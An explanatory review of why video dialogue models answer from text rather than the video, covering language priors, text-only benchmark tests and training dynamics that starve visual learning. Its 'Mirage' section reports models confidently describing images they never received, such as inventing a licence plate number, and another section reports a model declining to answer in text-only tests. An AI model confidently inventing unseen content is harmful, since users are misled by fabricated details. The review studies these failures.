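# Why video dialogue models answer from text instead of the video, and training losses meant to prevent it

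## Video-grounded dialogue, language priors and hallucination

Video-grounded dialogue is the task of answering the next question in a conversation about a video, given the video and the conversation so far. *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* (Alamri, Cartillier and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with the example of a security guard who asks an assistant whether anyone has carried a red handbag through part of a site in the past week. The assistant replies that a woman in a blue suit did, and the guard asks whether the exit cameras show her leaving with it. Such systems could also help people with impaired sight ask about a clip they cannot watch.

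A video-grounded dialogue model receives the video along with the question, the earlier questions and answers, and often a written caption. The text is frequently enough to guess what a person would answer, so a model that relies on it can score well on a benchmark and still state things the video does not show. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, to penalize answers based on text alone more heavily. Whether that works depends on what exactly goes wrong when a model answers from text, and researchers use overlapping names for several different faults.

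### A conversation about a box

One conversation in Alamri and colleagues' AVSD dataset is about a short clip of a woman in a bedroom. The person answering questions had watched the clip, while the person asking them had seen three still frames. The questioner asked what the woman does with the box. She puts it on the bed, opens it, pulls out clothing, then folds up the empty box and tosses it. The questioner followed up and learned that she tosses it towards the wall. She says nothing, and the only sounds are the box closing and hitting the wall. The questioner later asked what she does after putting the clothes on, and finally whether she walks away in the new shirt. She doesn't, because the scene ends as the box hits the floor.

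These questions differ in how much they need the clip. If people alone in a room seldom talk, "no" is a safe guess for whether she says anything. The conversation already answers the question about what she does after putting on the clothes, since the folding and tossing came up five questions earlier. The final question is worded as if she walks away, so a reader with only the text would probably say yes.

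### The model and its training

A video dialogue model assigns a probability p(a | v, h, q) to each possible answer a, given the video v, the dialogue history h (the earlier questions and answers, together with any caption) and the current question q. *C³* (2021), a paper on contrastive training for the task, states the objective as returning the most probable answer. *VGNMN* (2021) points out that ordinary video question answering is the same problem without the history, usually with a one-word answer.

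Models that write free-form answers do so one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a piece of a word):

p(a | v, h, q) = p(a₁ | v, h, q) × p(a₂ | a₁, v, h, q) × p(a₃ | a₁, a₂, v, h, q) × …

The model adds each word it produces to the text it uses to predict the next one. After "yes, he wears", it can predict "glasses" with little information from the video.

Current vision-language models add visual input to an existing language model. A visual encoder turns the image or sampled video frames into vectors, a connector converts these into input for the language model, and the language model's layers process them together with the text. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes this structure for still images. *VADER* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination in video models, describes the video version, in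 which the visual vectors also carry information about time.

The standard training loss is cross-entropy. Training runs through recorded conversations and, at each word of the human answer, charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word:

loss = −[log p(a₁ | v, h, q) + log p(a₂ | a₁, v, h, q) + …]

With natural logarithms, the loss for a recorded word is 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total loss, which makes the recorded answers more probable. The loss depends only on the probability, so it is the same whether the model reaches 0.9 by using the caption or the frames.

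Minimizing cross-entropy also pushes a model's probabilities toward the observed frequencies of answers. Suppose the recorded answer to "does the man wear glasses?" is "yes" in 20% of conversations with similar text. A model without the video does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.2, for an average loss of 0.50 per question, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Ordinary training therefore teaches the model to estimate answers from text, even when that isn't the goal.

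### Prior, shortcut, copying and hallucination

That estimate is the language prior, p(a | h, q), which is the probability a model gives an answer from text and learned world knowledge alone. In a stock example from still images, a model asked the colour of a banana may answer "yellow" although the banana in the picture is green. Long and colleagues use "language prior" for the model's reliance on such patterns. This is a different quantity, because a model can have a strong prior about bananas and still answer from the picture whenever the two disagree.

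A text shortcut is a pattern in the text of the training data that predicts the answer and lets the model answer without using the video. The repeated answer about the folded box is one example, but some shortcuts don't need the dialogue history. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2022) note in *Information-Theoretic Text Hallucination Reduction for Video-grounded Dialogue* that the question alone gives away the answer in some AVSD samples.

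Grounding here means that the answer depends on what the video shows. The obvious check is to withhold the visual input and see whether the answer changes. Long and colleagues use this check to sort still-image questions, treating a question as vision-dependent if the model's answer changes. The result is only a proxy, because a model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, even to a question that can't be answered without seeing it. In the video literature, "grounding" can also mean finding the segment of video that bears on a question.

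A hallucination is a statement about the video that the video does not support. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video models, defines it as plausible text that contradicts the video, but its categories also include claims that the video neither supports nor contradicts. Definitions are less settled in work on text-only models. *HalluLens* (2025) distinguishes hallucination from factual error, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines it as a confident incorrect response and finds that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination do the same. The distinction between facts about the world and facts about the input matters for video, because a model can be right that bananas are yellow and still hallucinate by calling a green banana in the clip yellow.

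Text copying is the reuse of words from the question, caption or history without regard to what was asked. Yoon and colleagues call it "text hallucination", an unfortunate term because a copied answer need not be false. In one of their examples, the question is what two people are both wearing, and a model answers that they both have black hair. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the question.

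### Where the terms come apart

Suppose a model is asked whether a man in a clip wears glasses, and it answers "yes" because the caption mentions that he is reading. If he does wear glasses, the video supports the answer, so the model has not hallucinated. But the answer is not grounded in the video, because the model would still say "yes" if the clip showed a man without glasses and the text stayed the same. Accuracy does not distinguish such answers from those that use the video. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about still images.

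Some evidence suggests that the problem is common in video. In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) studied three systems that answer single questions about long videos, using an automatic tool to check the claims in each answer against sampled frames. Between 42% and 65% of the correct answers lacked sufficient visual support. Some of these answers may still have relied on the video, since sampled frames can miss evidence that the system used. On a second dataset, the tool flagged nearly every output, which Gong and colleagues attribute to long answers and sparse frames.

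Copying from the dialogue history is sometimes correct. Suppose the questioner in the bedroom conversation had asked "where does she toss it?" A good answer is that she tosses the box towards the wall. The model should take "box" from the history, which settles what "it" refers to, but it has to get "wall" from the clip. Such questions are common. Alamri and colleagues found words like "her", "they" and "it" in 55.2% of the questions in their dataset. A count of words shared with the history treats "box" in this answer much as it treats the black hair. A better test is to change the question to "what colour is it?" A model that used the history to resolve the pronoun will name a colour, whereas one that copies indiscriminately may well report the tossing again.

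Missing visual evidence can also cause a false answer, without any influence from the text. Thin glasses on a distant face may leave no usable trace in the encoder's output, and a video model may never receive the frame in which the man turns towards the camera. If the model then answers that he isn't wearing glasses, it has hallucinated. Huang and colleagues separate two kinds of error by what the video contains. A model that reports a person standing up has distorted an event if the clip shows that person sitting down, and fabricated one if the clip shows no such movement. This classification is useful for scoring, but it doesn't show whether the encoder missed the evidence or the language model overrode it.

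Researchers have looked for the cause inside still-image models. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten models pictures with altered properties, such as a blue banana. Simple classifiers applied to the models' early layers recovered the displayed property about as well when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, so a failure to perceive the property is an unlikely explanation for those errors. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, found something similar in three models on yes-or-no questions about objects. In 68–91% of errors, the correct answer was the top candidate at some middle layer. However, when Zhang replaced single internal states in a failing run with states from a run the model got right, the final answers almost never changed. Information that can be decoded from a model's internal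 states may play no part in its answer, so finding it there does not by itself show that the text caused the error.

### How much weight the text should get

Yoon and colleagues illustrate copying with the question "does the man wear glasses?", which a system answers wrongly without using the video. The same question can show how a language prior affects an answer, using invented numbers. Suppose the probability of "yes, he wears glasses" based on the text alone is 0.2, and frames like those in the video are six times as likely if the man wears glasses as if he does not.

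Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying odds. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.25 to 1. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6, so the model answers "yes". Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The text contributes −1.39 and the video +1.79, which gives +0.41, and any positive total means "yes".

Halving the weight of the visual evidence on that scale reduces the video's contribution to 0.90 and the total to −0.49, which lowers the probability of "yes" to about 38%. The model therefore answers "no", even though its visual evidence favored the correct answer, "yes".

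| Evidence used | Odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| Text, and video at half weight | 0.61 to 1 | 38% |
| Text, and video at full weight | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Video alone, from even odds | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The answer flips once the video's weight falls below roughly 77% of what it should be. Doubling the text's weight has the same effect on the decision as halving the video's, since both double the text's weight relative to the video's.

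Removing the text prior can create hallucinations, as counting cases shows. Suppose the man wears glasses in 20 of 100 clips with similar text. A dark line around the eyes shows up in 12 of those 20 clips and in 8 of the other 80, so it is six times as likely when he wears glasses. Of the 20 clips with the line, 12 show a man with glasses. That is 60%, the figure that full use of both sources gave, so a model that dropped the prior and reported 86% would be badly overconfident. With a weaker cue, favouring "yes" by only 3 to 1, dropping the prior also changes the answer. Text and video together give 43%, so the answer is "no". The video alone gives 75%, so the answer is "yes", which would be false more often than true.

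Accuracy on the same 100 clips barely reflects this fault. A model that gives the dark line its full weight answers "yes" to the 20 clips that have it and "no" to the rest, and gets 84 right. The model that gives the video half weight always answers "no" and still gets 80 right, although it misses every pair of glasses.

How much a model should rely on its language prior depends on where it will be used. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) study this for still images in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, where a model must pick the caption that fits a picture. They divide the model's score for a caption by the caption's language prior raised to a power α, so α = 0 leaves the prior in place and α = 1 removes it. The prior helps when the wrong captions are scrambled sentences about a white duck, because scrambled sentences are improbable as language. When the choice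 is between people posing in a kitchen and people cooking in one, the prior favours cooking, the more common caption, even if the people in the picture are posing.

Their derivation assumes that things look the same in training and in use, and that only the frequency of the descriptions changes. Glasses fit that assumption well. If the 0.2 came from clips of young men and the model now answers questions about clips from a retirement home where 60% of the men wear glasses, the text should contribute odds of 1.5 to 1. The same frames then make "yes" 90% probable.

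## How much can be answered without the video

In a text-only test, a model answers the same questions without the video or image. If it still does well, the text must contain enough clues to answer them. Researchers have run such tests on video dialogue since the task began, and more recently on the leading commercial models.

### What AVSD puts in the text

The AVSD conversations are about clips from Charades, a collection of household activity videos averaging about 30 seconds. Crowd workers wrote short scripts for Charades, and other workers filmed themselves acting them out. To build AVSD, Alamri and colleagues paired workers for a ten-question conversation about each of 11,816 clips. The answerer watched the clip and read its script. A model receives the same script at the start of the dialogue history, so it learns from answers by someone who had just read the text it is given.

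The conversation itself reveals much of what happens in the clip. The questioners had seen only three frames of it, but after ten answers they wrote a summary. Alamri and colleagues compared these summaries with ones written by people who had watched the clip. On CIDEr, a score based on shared wording, the questioners got 0.297 and another viewer got 0.429. A model also needs the conversation history to work out what the pronouns in more than half of the questions refer to.

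To see how much each input contributes, Alamri and colleagues trained a separate model on each combination of inputs. The models ranked 100 candidate answers: the human answer, 50 answers to similar questions about other videos, 30 of the most common answers in the dataset and 19 random ones. A model scores 1 for ranking the human answer first, 1/2 for ranking it second, 1/3 for third and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores, multiplied by 100. Random ordering would score about 5.

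| Input | Mean reciprocal rank | Human answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 36.12 | 20.0% |
| Question and script | 37.42 | 21.0% |
| Question and video | 39.36 | 22.3% |
| Question and history | 50.40 | 32.8% |
| Question, history and video | 53.41 | 36.2% |

Adding the dialogue history to the question raises the score by 14.3 points. Adding the video raises it by 3.2 points without the history and 3.0 points with it. A model that never receives the video gets 94% of the best score. The script contributes little by itself, so most of the history's value comes from the earlier questions and answers.

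This doesn't show that the full model ignores the video, because the text-only model is a different network trained without it. The gain from video may also have been small because of the technology of the time. The models received features from an action-recognition network applied to 40 frames, and a better encoder might have added more. As one would expect, the gain was larger on questions with words such as "after" or "then". On these, adding the video to the question improved the human answer's average rank from 7.31 to 5.98, compared with 6.91 to 6.52 on questions about sound.

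The history's large contribution is also hard to interpret. A model may use the history to work out what "it" refers to, to rule out candidates that belong to some other video, or to repeat a fact from an earlier answer. All three raise the rank of the human answer, but only the last is clearly a way to avoid using the video.

### Captions in the dialogue challenges

AVSD was a track in the seventh, eighth and tenth Dialog System Technology Challenges (DSTC7, DSTC8 and DSTC10), a series of research competitions. In DSTC7 and DSTC8, systems could read human descriptions of the video at test time. Some of the organizers later reported in *Audio-Visual Scene-Aware Dialog and Reasoning* (Shah, Geng and colleagues, 2021) that systems that used the descriptions did significantly better than systems that didn't, and that some descriptions already contained parts of the answers. Models could also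 fall back on frequent answers, such as "two people" when asked how many are in the scene.

The descriptions included the questioner's closing summary as well as the caption. This is a serious leak because the questioner wrote the summary after hearing all ten answers, so a system answering an early question could read about things that only come up later. In the bedroom conversation, the summary describes the woman opening the box, taking out a new shirt and putting it on, which is most of what a system needs to answer "what does she do with the box?"

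*Bridging Text and Video* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), the winning DSTC8 entry, adapted the language model GPT-2 to the task and tested it with and without the video, showing how well a system could answer from the text alone. The DSTC8 organizers had people rate some systems' answers on a five-level scale for correctness, naturalness, informativeness and appropriateness.

| Input to the system | CIDEr, DSTC7 | CIDEr, DSTC8 | Human rating, DSTC8 |
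|---|---|---|---|
| Text with captions | 1.261 | 1.231 | 3.934 |
| Text with captions, and video | 1.282 | 1.226 | 3.895 |
| Text without captions, and video | 1.052 | 1.022 | not rated |

The text-only version got the highest human rating of any DSTC8 submission, within 0.07 of the 4.000 that raters gave to reference answers written by people who had watched the video. Its lead over the version with video is too small to suggest that the video hurt performance. Li and colleagues got a little more out of the video by also training the model to predict upcoming video features, which raised CIDEr to 1.308 on DSTC7 and 1.240 on DSTC8.

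Removing the captions and summaries lowered CIDEr by about 0.2, far more than removing the video did. In Alamri and colleagues' experiment, the script had hardly mattered. The summary probably accounts for some of the difference, and GPT-2, which was pretrained on a large amount of text, may have made better use of a caption than the small networks of 2019. Li and colleagues did not include a system with neither captions nor video in their comparison, so it is unclear how much the video made up for the missing captions.

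Under DSTC10's new rules, systems could still train on the human captions but no longer received them at test time, and they had to identify the video segments that supported each answer. Shah and colleagues built a system for these rules by training one model with captions and a second model, without captions, to match the first one's word probabilities. Combined with an older system, the second model scored 1.079 CIDEr on the DSTC7 test set, compared with 1.094 for the best DSTC7 entry, which used captions. The score doesn't show whether the second model learned to extract from the video what the captions had supplied, to make better guesses, or both.

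The evidence requirement may not show whether a system answered from the video, although it looks like a more direct check. Shah and colleagues' better method for finding segments takes the question and answer as input and searches for a segment that fits them, so it could find the right segment for an answer that the system had produced from text. The segments it found had an average overlap of 0.521 with those that human annotators chose, where 1 is a perfect match.

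### Text-only tests of current models

Tests of current models mostly use single multiple-choice questions about a video, with no conversation. In *Watch Before You Answer* (April 2026), Zhang, Hwang and colleagues gave 17 models the questions and options from three popular benchmarks without the videos or subtitles. The benchmarks were VideoMME, which covers general video understanding, VideoMMMU, which covers lecture-style videos from several academic disciplines, and MMVU, which covers college-level subject knowledge.

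| Benchmark | Random choice | GPT-5, text only | Gemini 3.1 Pro, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| VideoMMMU | 9.8% | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| MMVU | 19.8% | 57.1% | 63.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40–60% of the questions can be answered from text alone. That is too high, because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then

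accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75.

If a model guesses at random among the four options whenever it can't answer a question, GPT-5's 48.2% on VideoMME implies that it can answer about 31% of the questions without guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 58.2% implies about 44%. But a model that could only rule out two wrong options on every question, and guessed between the other two, would get 50%.

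Zhang and colleagues sort the questions that models answer without video into four kinds:

- **Wording that gives the answer away.** One question is how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and the correct option is that it becomes more colourful.
- **General knowledge.** A person descending a cliff relies on a rope for support.
- **Elimination.** Someone pouring cooking oil is unlikely to pour it into the sink or onto the floor, which leaves the wok.
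- **Imagined content.** Asked what a cat is doing, a model pictures a typical cat and answers that it is grooming itself, which happens to be right.

A model can answer such questions without any visual training. GPT-OSS-120B, which handles only text, got 45.0% on VideoMME, about the same as GPT-5-mini. The same patterns occur in training data. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 30.9% of the questions in one widely used training set without visual input. Zhang and colleagues then trained a model on only the remaining questions.

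Refusals can make a benchmark look more dependent on video than it is. VideoMME reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without the video, as evidence that the questions require it. But random choice gives 25%, which suggests that lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the low score. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often declined to answer. When they told it to make its best guess and not refuse, it scored 41.4%.

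Tests of more recent models on larger sets of benchmarks found similar results. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks in October 2026. On 35 of them, methods that use no frames came within five percentage points of a reference model that had the full video. On 17 of these, methods that used only the answer options, without the question, came that close. In one question from ExAct, a benchmark on judging physical skills, the options are five pieces of expert commentary. Four refer to "the player" and the correct one refers to "the participant". Claude Opus 5 picked the right option on 240 of 300 ExAct questions from the options alone. Some of the 35 benchmarks, however, are on the list because the reference model does little better than chance on them even with the video.

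In this audit, 34% of benchmarks released after 2024 fail before a model receives any frames, compared with 19% of those released through 2024. Song and colleagues suspect that the increase is partly due to using language models to write questions and options.

The share of accuracy a model keeps without the video depends on whether chance is subtracted. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six benchmarks in November 2026. Without video, it kept 51% of its accuracy on average, or 29% after they subtracted the score expected from random choice. The corrected figure ranged from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person video. Results with a black video of the same length were within about four points of those with no video.

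Guessing is much harder for models when they have no options to choose from. On *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about brief events, six models answered between 1.3% and 11.0% of the open-ended questions correctly without the video, and did better on the multiple-choice ones. Video dialogue is also open-ended, which should make it harder to answer without the video than VideoMME. But a dialogue model can also draw on the dialogue history, which a standalone question lacks. The multiple-choice percentages therefore can't be treated as either an upper or a lower bound for dialogue.

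### Models that describe images they never received

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave models 200 questions that refer to a picture, such as a request to read a license plate, without including the picture or telling the models it was missing. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, supplied a Texas plate number. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described details of the missing picture this way 90–100% of the time.

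They then ran six benchmarks the same way, two about video (VideoMME and VideoMMMU) and four about still images. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its normal accuracy. This ratio averaged 70–80% across four models and ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks.

The ratio overstates how much a model can answer without the images, because it doesn't correct for chance. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that gets 80% with the images and guesses at random without them would score about 50% without them, a ratio of 62.5%. On MMMU-Pro, a still-image benchmark of academic questions with four options, GPT-5.1 got 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them, a ratio of 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores lowers the ratio to 45%.

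Some of the success without images may also come from memorization, and a memorized answer would not help with a new video. All the benchmark prompts named the dataset, and Asadi and colleagues found that naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two benchmarks. They suggest that models have learned the datasets' patterns, or even leaked test questions, from their training data.

Asadi and colleagues' most striking result came from Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the private test set, it beat all the leading image models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because this version of Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before ReXVQA. The comparison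 favors the small model, because it had been trained on similar questions and the radiologists presumably had not. Still, the result shows that the text of a medical imaging benchmark can contain enough regularities for a top score.

### When models know they are guessing

Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 on three still-image benchmarks with an added instruction in which they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 subject categories, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

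To explain this, Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told the image is missing reasons cautiously from what the question states, while a model that behaves as if it has an image also uses less obvious patterns in how such questions are written. If they are right, text-only tests that tell the model the image is missing will underestimate how much it can get from text, and people who use such tests to select questions that need an image will include some that can be answered without one.

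The evidence for two modes is limited, though. It comes from one model, and the two conditions differ in more than what the model was told about the image, because the added instruction also asked for a written reason for the choice. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism.

A text-only score is best read as a minimum, because it is the accuracy that one model reached from text under one prompt, and changing the prompt's wording can raise or lower it. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better once Zhang and colleagues told it that the video was unavailable and that it had to guess, but GPT-5.1 did worse when it got a similar message. Gemini had scored lower without the message because of refusals, which reduce a text-only score without making the questions any more dependent on the video. Zhang and colleagues' standard prompt asked for the most likely answer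 based on the question and options, which is close to the guessing condition, so their figures may be somewhat low.

### Does a model that can do without the video ignore it?

The evidence is against the general claim that models ignore the video, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not make that claim.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and two newer models use video when the text gives them little information. Without video, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 58.2% on VideoMME but only 23.9% on questions from Video-Index that Song and colleagues had selected to resist guessing. With the video and tools for inspecting it, the model got 54.7% on the Video-Index questions. The newer models gained more, with GPT-6 Astra rising from 18.7% to 79.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 20.7% to 71.5%. Human volunteers scored 55.0% with the video.

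Asadi and colleagues' data allow a sharper check on still images. They removed every question that at least one of three models, including GPT-5.1, had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1 then answered 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly when given the images. It had answered none of these correctly from text alone, so it could not have reached that score by ignoring the images.

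On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscopy questions, the same procedure gave a very different result. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is no better than chance on questions with up to five options. A score can fall this low because the procedure discards the questions the model guessed correctly from text and keeps those it got wrong, so a model that sticks to its guesses will do badly. GPT-5.1 may have ignored the microscope images, or it may equally have tried to use them and failed to make out what they show.

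So the same model can depend heavily on images in one benchmark and gain almost nothing from them in another. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 40.3% on NExT-QA, a benchmark about everyday actions, without the video and 86.7% with it. The video must therefore have turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 46 of every 100 questions. But a text-only test can't show whether the model also uses the video, when it has it, on the 40 questions it gets right without it.

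Two different models could produce those numbers. One answers from the text alone whenever the question suggests a confident answer, and the other always uses the video. A researcher has to keep the text the same and change what happens in the video to tell them apart. If the new video shows someone pouring the cooking oil into the sink, the first model will still answer that the oil goes into the wok.

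## Why models follow the text even when the video is present

A model may report that the oil goes into the wok even though its input video shows someone pouring it into the sink. Researchers have offered three explanations for such errors. Training may do little to improve a model's use of video once the text predicts the answers well. The language model may also have learned strong expectations from its earlier training on text, and these may affect an answer more as it gets longer. Finally, a false statement earlier in the conversation may outweigh what the video shows. More than one explanation can apply to the same model, but they need different remedies. For example, a new loss can change how a model learns from video, but a model that relies on false statements may have to train on conversations that contain some.

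### How a good text predictor slows visual learning

A model with only two inputs is enough to show the effect. It answers yes-or-no questions from a text feature t and a visual feature v, each positive when it points to "yes" and negative when it points to "no". The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of "yes":

z = wₜt + wᵥv, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

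When the recorded answer is "yes", the cross-entropy loss is −log p. Its derivative with respect to z is p − 1, so by the chain rule the gradient for the visual weight is

∂loss/∂wᵥ = (p − 1)v

Training changes the weight in proportion to this gradient. At the start both weights are zero, so p is 0.5 and the factor p − 1 has size 0.5. Once the text gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, the factor has size 0.05, and the weight on the same visual feature gets a tenth of the update it got at the start. A language model chooses among many thousands of words instead of two answers, but the gradient for the score of the recorded word is still p − 1.

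Suppose both features always point to the right answer, but the text feature is three times as large (3 against 1). The text weight then grows three times as fast, and the model multiplies it by a feature three times as large, so the text contributes nine times as much to z as the video does. When p reaches 0.95, z is 2.94, of which 2.65 comes from the text and 0.29 from the video. If the text now points to "no" and the video to "yes", z is −2.36 and the model gives "yes" a probability of 9%. A model trained for the same time on the visual feature alone would have reached a z of 0.82, so training with the text reduced the visual weight's growth by almost two thirds. Further training doesn't correct this imbalance, because the ratio stays at nine to one.

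Examples where the text is wrong correct the model's reliance on text. Suppose the text points to the wrong answer in 5 of 100 examples, and the model follows the text with 95% confidence in all 100. The 95 ordinary examples each push both the text weight and the visual weight up by 0.05, for a total of 4.75 on each weight. The 5 exceptions each push the visual weight up by 0.95 and the text weight down by 0.95, which is also a total of 4.75 on each. The text weight therefore stops growing, while the visual weight continues to grow.

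In this small model, reliance on text is temporary if the training data contains even a few exceptions. The bias lasts only if the data contains almost no exceptions, training stops early, or the network fits the exceptions another way. A large network can memorize them, after which they too produce almost no gradient.

### Competition between inputs in deep networks

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) call the general effect gradient starvation. In their theory, a network with more parameters than it needs can minimize cross-entropy using only some of the predictive features and never learn the others.

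Deep networks can make the imbalance worse, because the features themselves have to develop during training. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, analyzed a network that has a separate encoder for each input and adds the encoders' outputs to choose among K classes. Let Γ measure how well an encoder has picked up the feature that identifies a class. Early in training, each step increases Γ by roughly

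ηAΓ^(q−1), with q at least 3,

where η is the learning rate and A stays roughly constant. The larger Γ is, the faster it grows in relative terms, so small leads widen. With q = 3 and the same A for both encoders, suppose that Γ starts at 0.011 for text and 0.010 for video. By the time the text encoder reaches 1, the video encoder has only reached 0.10. A 10% lead has become a tenfold one. The loss then falls, which leaves little gradient for the video encoder.

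The initial values of Γ depend partly on random starting weights, so training can favor the less informative input. Huang and colleagues prove that the full network can classify every training example correctly while one of its encoders does poorly by itself. Their theorem guarantees only that this encoder's error rate is at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes. They liken this to random guessing, but with 100 classes the bound is 1%, while random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time. The failures were larger in their experiment on classifying items from pictures and text, where the jointly trained image encoder misclassified every example in some classes that an image-only model could partly recognize.

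Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that a network comes to rely on whichever input it learns from fastest. They tested this on networks with one branch per input and connections between the branches. Their measure, the conditional utilization rate, is the share of its accuracy that a branch loses without the other input:

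u(depth | colour) = (A − A′)/A

Here A is the accuracy of the colour-image branch when it also receives information from depth images, and A′ is its accuracy when a constant average replaces that information. For a model that recognizes hand gestures, the rate was 0.63 for what depth images add to the colour branch and 0.01 for what colour images add to the depth branch.

When Wu and colleagues balanced the speeds at which the model learned from its inputs, it generalized better on three datasets, including the gesture dataset. This suggests that the original model had failed to use some useful information, and that the rate of 0.01 does not simply mean that depth images already contain everything useful in the colour images. Both inputs in the gesture task are visual, so a bias toward text is only one case of a more general problem.

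The length of the one-sided phase depends on the architecture and the data. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) derives this length for networks whose layers only multiply and add. The phase lasts longer if the network combines its inputs in a later layer, while networks that combine them early largely avoid the bias. It also lasts longer if the inputs are correlated, as a video and its caption are. The bias can become permanent if the network overfits. The analysis uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, but the gradient of squared error also shrinks as the prediction improves. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes more of the problem to the part of the network that combines the inputs, where single neurons respond to several features at once and so entangle one input with another.

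It is unclear how strongly these theories apply to current vision-language models. These models start with a language model that already predicts text well, and the connector has to learn from the remaining error. This gives text a far bigger advantage than random starting weights could. But the visual encoder is usually pretrained too, and visual vectors often enter the language model at its first layer, which should help the model learn to use them if the result for linear networks carries over. Huang and colleagues exclude models with pretrained encoders from their analysis.

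### What the language model brings with it

Ren, Yu and colleagues found in *NoLan* (2026) that the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-13B produces "seven" for a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and produces the same answer without the picture. To find out whether the visual encoder or the language model causes such errors, they collected questions about whether an object appears in a photograph and kept the ones LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. They then compared the encoder's output for each photograph with its output for the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the object's name, which gave the right answer 83% of the time. They concluded that the encoder detects the objects and that the language model's priors are the main cause of the errors.

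Their other figures undercut this conclusion. The encoder recognized 98.3% of the objects that were present, and 83.7% of its "present" answers were correct. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that the object was present in about 82% of the questions, so answering "present" every time would have scored as much. When the object was absent, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time, and those are the cases in which LLaVA-1.5 reported something that wasn't there. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that models' early layers contain the displayed colour of a blue banana, which is better evidence that visual information reaches the language model.

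Ren and colleagues also compared the model's word probabilities with those its language model produced without the picture. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. It averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the picture changed the probabilities less when the model was wrong.

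Language priors overriding visual evidence would explain this result, but so would an encoder that extracts little from the picture, since the model would then have little reason to depart from its prior. Sorting answers by correctness also creates some of the difference. When the text suggests a wrong answer, the model can be right only if the picture changes the probabilities a lot, and all such cases end up in the correct group.

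### Visual influence as an answer gets longer

As an answer gets longer, the language model has more text from which to predict the next word. In *First Logit Boosting*, Ha, Baek and So (2026) had two 2023 vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, write detailed descriptions of still images. As the descriptions grew, the models gave lower probabilities to words for objects in the image and higher probabilities to words for hallucinated objects.

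As a model's description of a picture gets longer, the model assigns lower probability to the objects in the picture. One proposed explanation is the way models encode position. The picture comes at the beginning of the input, so every new word is farther from it than the last, and attention tends to weaken with distance. But the order in which people and models describe things could produce the same pattern. A description usually starts with the most obvious objects. By the fourth sentence, it has already named the dog and the sofa, and the objects left to mention are small, partly hidden or not in the picture. The probability of "dog" would then fall even if the model used the picture as much as before.

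They also found that nouns following "the" are more often correct than nouns following "a", which fits this alternative. "The" often refers back to something already named, while "a" usually introduces something new, so the hallucination rate at a given position depends partly on whether the sentence needs a new object.

Another approach, which may seem more direct, is to measure attention. For each new word, a model's attention layers compute weighted averages of the vectors at earlier positions. The sum of the weights on visual positions is the share of attention that goes to the video or image. These weights matter because they control how information moves between positions. But for several reasons, a falling share may not mean that the model uses the video less.

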